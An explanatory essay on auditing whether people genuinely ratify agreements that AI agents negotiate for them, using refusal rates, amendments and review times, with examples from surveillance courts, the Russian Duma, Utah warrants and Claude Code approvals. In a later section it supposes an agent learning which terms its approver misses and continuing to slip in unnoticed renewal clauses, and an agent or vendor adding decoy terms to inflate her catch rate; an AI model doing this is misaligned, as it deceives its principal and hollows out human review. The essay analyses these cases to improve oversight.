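# How to tell whether people genuinely ratify agreements that AI agents negotiate for them

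## What it means to ratify an agreement genuinely

Ratification is the approval by which a human makes a negotiated agreement binding. Union members ratify wage contracts and shareholders ratify mergers, usually after other people have negotiated them. AI systems now negotiate for people and firms too, and the human who approves the result may first see the terms on the approval screen. That approval may depend on the terms, or it may be a rubber stamp, which the human would have given whatever the terms were. Both kinds of approval leave the same record of a click, a name and a time.

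### From instruction to approval

Suppose a firm's purchasing manager tells an AI system to buy 50,000 cardboard boxes for delivery in March, at no more than 40 cents each. The AI system is the negotiating agent, and the firm, which the agreement will bind, is the principal. The agent trades offers with the supplier's agent, perhaps dozens in a few minutes, until they reach a draft. The draft sets a price of 38 cents a box and delivery in March, and it renews the order every year unless the firm cancels ninety days ahead. The software then shows the manager the draft or a summary of it. She can approve it, refuse it, or ask for a change, which reopens the bargaining. She is the approver, the human who ratifies the agreement. An approver may be the principal or, as here, someone acting for the principal.

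Her instruction covered price, quantity and date, but not renewal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says that computer scientists and lawyers both recognise the problem of under-specified instructions, but argues that computer scientists have thought much less about an agent's loyalty and the third parties it deals with. The renewal clause raises both problems, because the manager never ruled it out and the supplier profits from it. Her approval is the last chance for a human on the firm's side to notice the clause before it binds. Some deployments have no such check, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents closed deals without human sign-off.

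### Advisors, coaches and delegates

How much there is to ratify depends on how the human and the AI divide the work. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three divisions in an experiment with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had a private valuation of each colour and earned money by trading well. Everyone played three games, with a different kind of help on offer in each, and could ignore the help on any turn. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, powered all three:

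- The Advisor recommends an offer, or a reply to someone else's offer, and gives a reason. The player submits the recommendation or revises it.
- The Coach waits until the player has drafted a move and then comments on it.
- The Delegate composes the move and carries it out. The player can read its reasoning but cannot veto or change anything.

Only the Advisor puts the human in something like the approver's position, since a Delegate leaves the human nothing to ratify. Even the Advisor models ratification imperfectly, because a player who sent a recommended offer was approving a proposal that the other two players could still decline.

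When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% of the participants chose the Advisor and 19% chose the Delegate. Of the Advisor users who requested an offer, 70.6% sent it unchanged. Some of this may have been rubber-stamping, since players had 60 seconds a turn and the model used more than ten of them. But sending the offer unchanged was often sensible, because accepted trades that began with the Advisor created an average joint surplus of 3.20, against 2.68 for trades that players in the same games proposed unaided. The experiment included no deliberately bad recommendations, so nobody can tell whether a player who sent an offer unchanged had checked it first.

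The study also suggests that an attentive human does not necessarily improve the deal. When players edited the Advisor's offers, they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that this "human filter" threw away gains. Groups with the Delegate earned the most, although their advantage over human-only groups from an earlier study was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.10). But the experimenters had fixed every player's valuations in advance, so surplus was a complete measure of success. The purchasing manager, by contrast, dislikes automatic renewal, and her agent's instructions don't mention it. Ratification exists to catch such objections, so a measure of it should not also serve as a measure of profit.

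### What lawyers require

Lawyers have long faced this problem with human agents. In *Ratification*, DeMott describes ratification as a principal's assent to be bound by something an agent did without authority. She was the Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of United States common law on agency. By her account, ratification is one of the more demanding forms of consent in agency law. A principal can authorise an agent in advance in very general terms, but to ratify afterwards the principal must know all the material facts and assent to that particular act. In one case she discusses, a lawyer settled his client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client then accepted $25,000 from the state bar's compensation fund. The insurer argued that by taking this money he had ratified the settlement. The court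 declined to treat that as clear, because nothing in the papers he signed indicated that accepting the fund's payment would ratify the settlement.

Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification made in ignorance of material facts does not bind the principal, unless the principal knew that they lacked those facts and went ahead anyway. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) explains that courts infer that a principal accepted this risk if they knew something that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and did not investigate. In the Restatement's example, a buyer who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and ratifies the purchase without inspecting it must pay for the rewiring. In *Kristensen*, a marketing company had hired a firm that sent unlawful text messages. Their contract allowed text-message marketing, but the court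 held that the company had ratified nothing, because such an ordinary practice would not have prompted a reasonable person to investigate. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, is worded more strictly. It requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

Very little of this carries over to AI agents as law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency is a relationship between persons. Powell, writing on agency law and autonomous computer systems, notes that the Restatement treats a computer program as a mere instrument of whoever uses it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law, but notes a possible compromise in which agency doctrine applies more strongly to more autonomous systems.

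Electronic-commerce statutes, such as the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, also let electronic agents form a contract between their users even if no individual reviewed the terms. The model law of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, and an unexpected outcome alone is not enough to change that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that shopping agents can probably bind their users. So the box manager's approval makes the agreement binding only if the firm withheld from the agent the power to conclude it. In that case her click is probably an ordinary acceptance in law, not a ratification, and courts generally hold people to contracts they signed without reading.

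The knowledge requirement is still a good standard for measurement, but it is harder to meet when the agent is an AI. In agency law, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duties only if the agent first discloses, in good faith, the material facts that would affect the principal's judgment (section 8.06). Someone who approves an agreement from the agent's own summary depends on this disclosure. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duty of disclosure, or those of loyalty, care and obedience.

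The legal standard for assumed risk differs from the one needed here, because an approval can be binding without being genuine. A manager who approves a draft she knows she has not read has, in the Restatement's terms, accepted the risk, so the deal would stand even though she only rubber-stamped it.

Silence is a harder case. Zhu and colleagues propose a "veto window", in which the agent's action takes effect unless the user stops it in time. DeMott holds that a principal who learns all the facts and stays silent has not consented by silence alone, although courts may infer consent from past dealings or from a benefit the principal keeps. German law goes further and treats silence as refusal if the principal does not answer the other party's demand for a reply within two weeks. A veto window instead treats silence as approval, so a deal may go through without any human act to examine.

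### The counterfactual test

An approval is genuine if the approver had the power to refuse or change the agreement, and would have done so had it contained a term they object to. An agreement is objectionable if it has at least one term that the principal would refuse or change if they understood it. If the box firm never accepts automatic renewal, the draft above is objectionable, whatever the price.

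A person can pass this test for some kinds of terms and fail it for others. The manager might stop every order priced above 40 cents but miss every renewal clause. Each approval would then be genuine for the price but a rubber stamp for the renewal clause. Anyone measuring whether people ratify genuinely therefore has to state which terms the measurement covers.

Three conditions lie behind the test, and each can fail while the others hold.

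**Understanding.** The approver knows the material terms and what effect they would have. A manager who has read "renews annually" but does not realise that she must cancel ninety days ahead to prevent renewal does not understand the renewal term.

**Power to refuse.** The approver must be able to decline or reopen the deal without intolerable consequences. A small supplier may understand every clause of a contract with its only customer but sign because it would otherwise have to close. Company lawyers require both understanding and freedom to refuse. The Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes an approval that cures a disloyal act as full disclosure followed by "knowing and uncoerced assent".

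To ratify an agreement genuinely, the approver must actually decide differently when the terms are different. Someone can understand the terms, be free to refuse, and still approve everything because the agent has always been right before, or because they are tired at the end of the week. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence of "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents: after enough requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Much of that evidence concerns coding agents, which request permission to run commands or change files, so applying it to contracts is an inference, though a plausible one.

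Variation in an approver's decisions does not by itself show that they understand the agreements either. Someone who rejects every agreement over $10,000 and approves the rest is responding to the content, but only to one number in it.

A busy person who trusts a reliable agent and approves its drafts unread may be behaving reasonably. If bad terms are rare, the time saved may be worth more than the protection that reading would give. But the person's approval then adds no protection beyond what the agent provides, which matters to anyone who counts the approval as a safeguard. Data-protection regulators make a similar distinction when they test whether human involvement in an automated decision is meaningful.

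### Responsiveness, with numbers

Nobody can rerun a single approval with a worse contract to see whether the person would still have approved it. Over many agreements, though, this question becomes a comparison of rates, and four quantities are enough to make it.

The base rate is the share of agreements sent for approval that are objectionable. The catch rate is the share of objectionable agreements that the approver refuses or sends back. The false-refusal rate is the share of unobjectionable agreements that the approver refuses or sends back. Responsiveness is the catch rate minus the false-refusal rate. If it is zero, approval does not depend on content.

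Take 200 agreements, of which 20 are objectionable, a base rate of 10%, and give the same pile to four imaginary approvers.

| Approver | Refused, of 20 objectionable | Refused, of 180 unobjectionable | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the drafts | 14 | 9 | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| Refuses 10% at random | 2 | 18 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
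| Refuses everything | 20 | 180 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

(The figures for the random approver are averages; chance would move them a little in any one pile.)

The reader screens agreements better than the random approver, though an auditor who saw only their total refusals, 23 and 20, would think them about equally careful. Of the 177 agreements the reader approves, 6 (3.4%) are objectionable. For the random approver it is 18 of 180 (10%), exactly the share in the original pile, so refusing at random did not lower the risk that an approved agreement is objectionable. The formula has to include the false-refusal rate because, as the last row shows, someone who refuses everything catches every bad term without exercising any judgement.

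The overall refusal rate is bC + (1 − b)F, where b is the base rate of agreements a person should refuse, C is the catch rate (the share of those they do refuse), and F is the false-refusal rate (the share of acceptable agreements they refuse). If b = 0.1, C = 0.70 and F = 0.05, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 11.5%. Many other combinations of b, C and F give the same total.

Frequent approval therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping. If the negotiating agent improves until only 10 agreements in 1,000 are objectionable, a perfect approver will approve 990 of the 1,000. An approver who refuses one in a hundred at random will also approve about 990, but the perfect approver has a responsiveness of 100 points and the random one has zero. As agents improve, a diligent approver's record will look more like that of someone who approves without reading.

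### Why indicators are needed

Observers cannot directly see whether an approver understands an agreement, has the power to refuse it, or would have decided differently had the terms been different. Understanding is a mental state. The power to refuse depends on what would happen after a refusal, which the approver may never have tried. The third condition concerns agreements the approver was never shown. Observers can instead use five indirect indicators: how often approvers refuse or amend agreements, how long they spend on review, how well they can answer questions about the terms, whether they detect planted terms, and how often surprise follows approval. A planted term is one that a tester alters on purpose, and blocks from taking effect, to find out whether the approver notices it. Surprise means that the principal discovers, after approval, a term they did not expect and would have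 contested.

Calculating the rates in the table also requires knowing which agreements were objectionable, which the approver's own decisions cannot show. When testers plant a bad term, they know the agreement is objectionable because they wrote the term. For ordinary agreements, the usual method is to have other people review a random sample without knowing the original decisions. These reviewers also make mistakes, and each mistake puts an agreement in the wrong column, which distorts the catch rate and the false-refusal rate.

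## Counting refusals and amendments

The refusal rate is the easiest of the five indicators to compute, because any system that asks for approval can log what people approved and what they turned down. But a low rate is hard to interpret, because it can come from careless review or from good drafts. Two auditors with the same log can also report very different rates, depending on what each counts as a refusal.

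### What to count

Suppose the box firm's agent brings the purchasing manager 100 negotiations in a year. She approves 80 drafts as they arrive. She sends 12 back for a change and approves the revised version, and she refuses 5 outright. In the other 3 she asks a pointed question before recording any decision, and the agent drops the deal. An auditor could summarise her year in at least four ways:

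| Numerator and denominator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusals, out of recorded decisions on final versions | 5 of 97 | 5.2% |
| Contracts she changed, out of contracts she approved | 12 of 92 | 13.0% |
| Drafts she refused or returned, out of drafts she received | 17 of 112 | 15.2% |
| Negotiations she stopped or changed, out of all negotiations | 20 of 100 | 20.0% |

The last row fits the counterfactual test best because it measures how often the first terms the approver saw went through unaltered. On that basis, the refusal rate is the share of negotiations in which she refuses the deal, sends the draft back, or prompts someone to withdraw it. A draft that she returns three times counts once.

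The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search suspected foreign agents. It handles warrants rather than agreements, but counting its refusals raises the same problem. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an application as denied if the judge denies it, or if the government withdraws it or never files the final version after learning that the court would not grant it. The office counts a modification even if the court asked for it at the draft stage and the government wrote it into the final order.

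Under the rules, the Administrative Office also doesn't count a modification when the government adds facts to its application in response to the court's questions but leaves the proposed order unchanged.

To apply similar rules to contracts, a firm must keep the first version the approver saw, every later version, and a note of who asked for each change and why. Software that overwrites the draft whenever the approver comments on it destroys most of the evidence.

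### Comparing drafts

In *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'* (2015), a study of how much the Russian parliament changes the government's bills, Ben Noble points out that a raw count treats an amendment that corrects a comma like one that rewrites a policy, and that legislators propose some amendments only to raise an issue or their own profile. Several researchers have therefore compared the bill as introduced with the law as passed. The simplest method is to measure the difference in length. Martin and Vanberg, whose method Noble describes, add up the articles that legislators altered, deleted or inserted. Pedrazzani and Zucchini count how often each word appears in the two versions and sum the differences. They correct for replaced words, which would otherwise count twice, as one word lost and one gained.

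Word counts can both overstate and understate changes to a contract. Replacing "vendor" with "supplier" throughout a long contract changes dozens of words without changing anyone's obligations. Changing "The supplier will compensate the buyer" to "The buyer will compensate the supplier" reverses who pays, but the word-frequency method finds no difference because the two sentences contain the same words.

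A better procedure uses software to find every difference and people to classify them. The Administrative Office's list of substantive changes is a useful model. It includes a new reporting duty, a different target, altered rules for handling the information collected, and a shorter duration. A contract change is substantive if it alters what a party must pay or do, by when, for how long, or what happens if the party fails to do it. Two people should classify each change separately, because borderline cases are common and anyone with an interest in the total will be tempted to classify them to suit that interest.

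Even a substantive amendment can be wrongly counted as catching an objectionable term. Suppose the manager sends back the draft containing the automatic renewal clause only because she wants delivery in April instead of March. This raises her catch rate because the agreement was objectionable, but the renewal clause is still there when she approves the new version. The log therefore has to record whether the objectionable term itself changed.

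### What a refusal rate implies

The refusal rate R combines refusals of objectionable agreements with refusals of unobjectionable ones. With b for the base rate, C for the catch rate and F for the false-refusal rate, it is:

R = bC + (1 − b)F

The log supplies R and nothing else. Three unknowns remain on the right, and very different approvers can produce the same R. Each of these three refuses 30 agreements in every 1,000:

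| Approver | Base rate | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Objectionable agreements approved, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Catches little | 20% | 15% | 0% | 170 |
| Refuses at random | 20% | 3% | 3% | 194 |

So a 3% refusal rate is compatible with perfect review and with no review. But one useful conclusion does follow. F can't be negative, so bC can't be larger than R, and therefore:

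C ≤ R / b

The catch rate cannot exceed the refusal rate divided by the base rate. If an approver refuses 3% of agreements and 20% are objectionable, she catches at most 15% of the objectionable ones, even if every refusal is justified. If 10% are objectionable, she catches at most 30%. The same limit applies to responsiveness, which can't exceed the catch rate. When the base rate is at or below the refusal rate, the limit is 100%, so it doesn't constrain either measure.

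The ceiling on how many bad agreements an approver could have caught can only be evidence against her. A high refusal rate raises this ceiling but doesn't show that she catches any bad agreements, since she may be refusing good ones.

To calculate this ceiling on the catch rate, an auditor needs an estimate of the base rate, which can come from independent reviewers blindly re-reading a random sample. The sample has to include refused drafts, because approved agreements alone will understate the base rate if the approver refuses objectionable drafts more often than acceptable ones. If the reviewers find 30 objectionable agreements in a sample of 300, the estimated base rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. An approver who refuses 3% of drafts can then catch at most 30% of the objectionable ones, or about 42% if the base rate is at the low end of the interval. Without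 examining any of her decisions, the auditor can conclude that the approver misses most objectionable agreements.

Short records can be informative too. If about 20% of a firm's agreements are objectionable and an approver catches even half of those, she has a 10% chance of refusing any given agreement. The chance that she would approve 40 in a row is then 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. If only 1% of agreements were objectionable, 40 straight approvals would be unremarkable.

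### Commands and plans in Claude Code

The largest body of data on how people respond to an AI agent's requests for approval concerns computer commands. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked users before it ran a command or modified a file, until Anthropic began to change that default in August 2026. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these prompts. But users reject 39% of the work plans that Claude presents for approval.

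Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The company published the figure to explain why an automated checker would replace the prompts by default, so it had a reason to present manual review as weak. The figure proves little by itself. If 1 command in 100 deserved refusal, users who refused 3% could be catching every one of them, along with a few harmless ones. If 1 in 10 did, they would be catching at most 30%. Anthropic's experiment, which swapped a dangerous command into the prompt, is much better evidence of what users miss.

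The contrast between commands and plans is more informative than either number. It shows that people are willing to say no to this agent and know how, so general deference to Claude can't explain why they approve nearly every command. The most obvious explanation is that they look harder at plans, but several others would produce the same contrast.

One possible explanation for the gap is arithmetical. A user who dislikes any step in a plan may reject the whole plan. Suppose a user objects to 3% of steps, independently of one another, and gives every step the same attention whether it arrives alone or in a plan. If one objection is enough to reject a plan, that user will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans with 16 steps. Nobody has shown that plans in Claude Code have 16 steps or that objections are independent, but the example shows that the gap doesn't have to come from extra care.

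A plan also gives people more to disagree about than a command does. A developer may reject a safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way. She may see rejecting it as an easy way to request a second version, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already under way. The two decisions may also be stages of a single review, since a developer who has just corrected a plan has less reason to object to the commands that carry it out. Similarly, if a firm asked its manager to approve the main terms before the bargaining and the contract afterwards, most of her refusals might come at the first stage, and an auditor who looked only at the second would underestimate how closely she reviews agreements.

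The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users saw. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and that nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If half of all commands that would normally need approval ran without a prompt, users would be rejecting 1.5% of them instead of 3%. The people who switch the prompts off were probably approving everything anyway, which would make the remaining users look more careful than average.

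In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93%. A fall in rejections from 7% to 3% could mean that people got lazier, that Claude proposed fewer bad commands, or that a different mix of commands reached the prompt.

### When the negotiator expects refusal

An approver who never refuses a draft may still influence its terms. Suppose the box firm's agent knows that the manager refuses automatic renewal, so it rejects the clause whenever a supplier proposes it. She then approves every draft, but the clause is missing because the agent expected her to refuse it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence "anticipated reactions". If it is common, a refusal rate near zero may be a sign of a powerful approver.

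Critics called the surveillance court a rubber stamp because official statistics showed it approving over 99% of applications. Its presiding judge replied in the *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013). He reported that in 24.4% of matters over three months, the court had prompted substantive changes to the information the government supplied or the authority it received. He explained that the 99% figure covered only final applications and left out those the government had altered or dropped earlier, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them.

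His letters also describe how this happens. The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then tell the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it.

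More recent figures show the size of the effect. According to the Justice Department (2026), the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025. The court approved surveillance in all of them and modified eight, or 3.2%. The department's letter also gives the court administrators' count, which starts from proposed applications and includes physical searches. Of 257 proposals, the court modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full, so 38.9% did not go through as the government first wrote them. (By coincidence, these are almost the same two rates as for commands and plans in Claude Code.)

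For this court, then, the defender is largely right, because anyone who looked only at final applications would miss most of the judges' interventions. These interventions could be counted because the judges told the government what they objected to and administrators recorded the result. But Friedrich's idea also covers cases where the government's lawyers know the judges well enough to write a better application in the first place, and no count of modifications can include those.

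The 38.9% is R in the equation, not a catch rate. Nobody outside the court knows which of the 257 proposals deserved refusal, so b, C and F are still unknown. Counted the same way, the Administrative Office's table for 2024 gives 79 of 307 decided applications, or 25.7%. The rate may have risen in 2025 because the judges became stricter or because the government sent them weaker applications, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

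Observers also disagreed about what the 2013 figure of 24.4% meant. Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, read it as the court sending back a quarter of the government's applications. That is too strong, since the figure includes matters in which the government only changed the information it had supplied. Walton warned that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call". Texas Public Radio (2013) noticed that he also described court staff meeting government lawyers as often as two or three times a week, which critics could take as a sign that the two sides worked too closely together.

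The same doubt would arise about a manager who chats with her negotiating agent throughout the bargaining. She may be improving the deal, or the agent may be persuading her to accept it before the formal review begins.

A firm can test AI agents directly for anticipated reactions, which would have been hard to do with government lawyers. It can run the same negotiations twice in simulation, telling the agent in one set that the manager will review every draft and in the other that drafts take effect without review. Independent readers then judge the drafts without knowing which set they came from. If the share of objectionable drafts is the same in both sets, the prospect of review isn't improving the terms. An agent that keeps no memory between deals and has no information about the manager's past decisions has little basis for anticipating her reactions.

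Even where the effect is real, it doesn't show that the approver still reviews the agreements. She may have been strict for a year, taught the agent what to avoid, and then stopped reading. Her reputation continues to protect the firm for a while, but she would now approve a bad term if one arrived, so by the counterfactual test her approvals are rubber stamps.

Worse, the agent may learn what she notices. Suppose that among 100 drafts, 10 are priced above her 40-cent limit and another 10 contain a renewal clause she would object to. She stops every overpriced draft and misses every renewal clause, so her refusal rate is 10%, the base rate of objectionable drafts is 20%, and her catch rate is 50%. The agent then learns from her refusals to stop offering high prices, but it keeps including renewal clauses. Now she refuses nothing, 10% of the drafts are objectionable, and her catch rate is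 zero. Her log looks the same as that of a perfect approver whose agent never brings her a bad term.

### Who asked for the change

Amendments seem to be stronger evidence than refusals, because somebody must have read the text closely enough to change it. But Noble's research shows that that person may not be the approver. According to his summary in The Conversation, he compared 837 bills that the Russian government or president introduced between 2008 and 2013 with the laws they became. Amendment was the norm, even though most people regarded the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, as a rubber stamp. One bill grew from two pages on registering aircraft to 65 pages that covered complicated tax rules.

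Noble then used statistical analysis and case studies of particular bills to look for the cause. The changes came mainly from disputes between members of the executive. Ministers who had lost an argument in cabinet, or had never heard about a colleague's bill, used the parliamentary stage to reopen the matter. The deputies ratified whatever the ministers settled on. Noble (2020) argues in *Authoritarian Amendments* that factions within an executive can use a legislature this way to monitor and constrain each other.

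Noble's *Amending budget bills in the Russian State Duma* shows that the government formally sponsored about 82% of the successful amendments to its own budget bills for 2008 to 2016. Across the 2007 to 2016 budgets, 99% of the amendments it sponsored succeeded. Deputies sometimes had influence, as when Communist deputies won an increase in healthcare spending in the 2014 budget, and some of the government's changes simply brought the figures up to date. From the 2003 budget onwards, the government also held "zero readings", consultations with legislators before it submitted the bill, so some of their influence may have come too early to show up in a count of amendments.

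The record of who proposed an amendment can also be misleading. A senior committee official told Noble that the government sometimes instructed committees to insert amendments under deputies' names. Approval software could cause the same confusion without anyone intending it. If the negotiating agent suggests an edit and the manager accepts it with one click, the system may log the amendment as hers and credit her with something the agent noticed.

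Disputes like the ministers' also happen in companies. The legal and finance departments may fight over a liability clause through three drafts while the official approver signs the result of each round. A supplier may run short of stock and reopen the price. Both situations produce heavily amended contracts, but those amendments are not evidence about the approver. An amendment should count towards her refusal rate only if she raised the objection herself, before the agent or a colleague pointed it out.

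### Distorting the count

Refusals and amendments are easy to manufacture once somebody uses them to measure an approver's care. An agent, or the company that sells it, can insert decoy terms for the approver to strike out. Unlike a planted term, a decoy takes effect if nobody objects. Noble considers something similar in the Duma, where the government might allow cosmetic changes in order to seem generous or let loyal deputies claim credit.

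Decoys inflate the catch rate as well as the refusal rate. Suppose 10 drafts in 100 contain a renewal clause that the manager never notices, so her catch rate is zero. The vendor now adds an absurd delivery fee to 30 of the drafts, 3 of which also have the renewal clause. She strikes out all 30 fees. She has now sent back 30 of 37 objectionable drafts, a catch rate of 81%, but all 10 renewal clauses still become binding. An auditor can look for decoys in the negotiation record by checking who first proposed each deleted term and whether the other side objected or gave anything up when it was deleted. A separate catch rate for each type of term would also expose the problem.

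Refusal quotas distort the count in the other direction. A firm worried about rubber-stamping might require its approvers to refuse at least 5% of agreements. If only 2% are objectionable, even a perfect approver must refuse some good agreements to comply. If R is the quota and b is the share of agreements that are objectionable, the false-refusal rate (the share of good agreements refused) must be at least (R − b) / (1 − b), which here is about 3%. A lazy approver can meet the same quota by refusing every twentieth draft unread. Refusals that cluster at the end of the month, or that fall mostly on small, unimportant deals, suggest that approvers are refusing agreements just to meet the quota.

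People can also change the count by changing the size of a deal. An approver who refuses everything above $10,000 will refuse a $12,000 order but approve it in three parts of $4,000. Splitting orders also increases the number of requests, which can lower the refusal rate. If a firm replaces 100 annual contracts with 5,200 weekly orders and the manager still refuses ten, her refusal rate drops from 10% to 0.2%, even if she reads them just as carefully.

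Bundling makes it harder to refuse a bad term. If the agent combines ten orders into one package and one has a bad term, the manager has to hold up nine good orders to stop it, so she may let it through even though she noticed it. If she does refuse the package, a count by order shows ten refusals, though she objected to only one order. The surveillance court's administrators report partial denials separately, for example when a judge approves some targets and rejects others. In 2025, including the 15 partial denials raises the total from 3 to 18. Firms that let approvers strike a single order from a package should also report those decisions separately, and should give refusal rates by order and by value alongside the rate for whole packages.

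## Measuring the time and attention given to review

Review time can sometimes distinguish a careful approver from one who has stopped reading when a refusal rate cannot. If the box firm's manager approves a 6,000-word contract eleven seconds after it reaches her, she hasn't read it, even if its terms are good. Approval software can record these times without any extra work from her. But people can spend a long time in front of a document without evaluating it, and they sometimes have good reasons for spending very little.

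### What a log records

A basic log records four times: when someone submitted the document, when the approver first opened it, when she decided, and when the decision took effect. Utah's electronic search warrant system stores all four to the second, and *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses them to study how judges review police requests. The opening time is the one logs record least often, and it is the most useful. Without it, an auditor can't separate the time a request waited from the time someone spent reading it.

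Software can record more between opening and decision:

- **Scrolling and pages opened.** The log shows which parts of the draft appeared on screen and for how long. A page that never appeared went unread in that window, but a page that did appear may have gone unread too.
- **Linked documents.** The log shows whether the manager opened the price schedule or the supplier's standard terms.
- **Questions.** The log keeps what she asked the agent or a colleague, and when.
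- **Idle time.** These are stretches with no typing, scrolling or cursor movement. She may be thinking hard or eating lunch.

The time between opening an agreement and deciding on it is the longest a person can have spent reading it in that session. She may have spent longer on it overall if she had a copy by email or read a nearly identical version the week before. An auditor has to rule this out before treating a short time as evidence of a cursory review. This is easier with Utah's judges, who usually first see a warrant request in the system and only occasionally talk to the police officer before deciding.

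### A floor from reading speed

The minimum time someone needs to read a whole document is its length divided by their reading speed. De Figueiredo and colleagues take the speed from a meta-analysis by Marc Brysbaert, which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At 240 words a minute, reading a 6,000-word contract once takes 25 minutes. That doesn't include time to look up a defined term, compare the price schedule with the order, or think about what happens if the firm misses a cancellation date.

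Lawyers and judges probably read legal text faster than the average adult, and people scanning for particular words can manage 600 words a minute or more, though comprehension falls as speed rises. An auditor who claims that somebody did not read a contract should therefore assume a fast reading speed. De Figueiredo and colleagues assumed speeds of up to 650 words a minute.

The same formula gives the largest share of the text that an approver could have read, which is her time multiplied by her speed and divided by the length. Suppose the manager approves the 6,000-word contract after three minutes:

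| Assumed speed (words a minute) | Time to read 6,000 words | Most she could read in 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 25 min | 12% |
| 450 | 13 min 20 s | 23% |
| 650 | 9 min 14 s | 33% |

Even at the fastest speed, she would have left two-thirds of the contract unread. So her approval can't have depended on every term, but it may have depended on some. She could have checked the price in five seconds, or searched for "renew" and gone straight to that clause. Times for individual pages help determine which terms she had time to read. If the 90-word renewal clause was on her screen for four seconds, she can have read at most 43 words of it at 650 words a minute.

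### Three minutes for a search warrant

Police in Utah who want a search warrant submit an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts that justify the search. The system alerts the judge on call and records the time from when the judge clicks on the file to when the judge approves or denies the request. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the times for more than 33,000 reviews by 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020, along with the text of the affidavits that judges approved.

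The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and about one in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved 93% of the applications that reached a decision on first submission and 98% eventually, or 90% and 97% if withdrawn applications are counted. Brief review seems to predate the software, since a 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings found a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

The median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds, but the median approved affidavit has 979 words, which take a little over four minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 238 words a minute. A substantial share of approvals were too fast for a full reading even at 650 words a minute. But about half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, such as the officer's qualifications. The median affidavit has only 465 words of facts, which take about two minutes at ordinary speed, so on these figures the typical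 judge had time to read the part that matters most. Reviews of under a minute are harder to defend, because 57 seconds is enough for only about 226 words at ordinary speed, and more than three-quarters of the affidavits have more than 226 words of facts.

A second test, which needs no assumption about reading speed, is whether review time rises with document length, as it should when people read documents in full. In the Utah data the correlation between the two was only 0.069. That probably understates the relationship, because judges sometimes left files open. The data still included an approval that took 43 hours, and a few extreme values can distort a correlation of this kind. After the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the type of crime, the district and the time of day, every extra 600 words added about a minute. Judges did spend longer on longer documents, but at roughly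 the pace of someone scanning for key words.

When de Figueiredo and colleagues presented early results, judges, lawyers and academics objected that the figures lumped together requests that need very different amounts of scrutiny. The researchers tested the main objections one at a time:

| Objection | Test | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests for drunk driving are urgent and nearly identical | Leave out drunk-driving warrants | 3:11, against 2:50 for all approvals |
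| Officers file near-copies for several suspects | Leave out affidavits that closely match another | 2:38, against 2:50 for all approvals |
| A second look at a corrected request is quick | Count first submissions only | 3:05, against 3:03 for all reviews |

None of these explains the short times. Some judges also reported that the software had thrown them out during a review, which might have restarted the timer. The researchers found no sign of that, but they concede their version of the data probably wouldn't have shown it.

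Expertise may explain some quick reviews. Judges in Utah reviewed warrants about 13 seconds faster with each year on the bench, and those who had worked as criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster on average than those who hadn't. The researchers suggest that defence work may have taught these judges where warrants go wrong, but also that a conservative state may appoint only the defence lawyers who are least sceptical of the police. If the first explanation is right, some of the quickest reviewers were also among the best.

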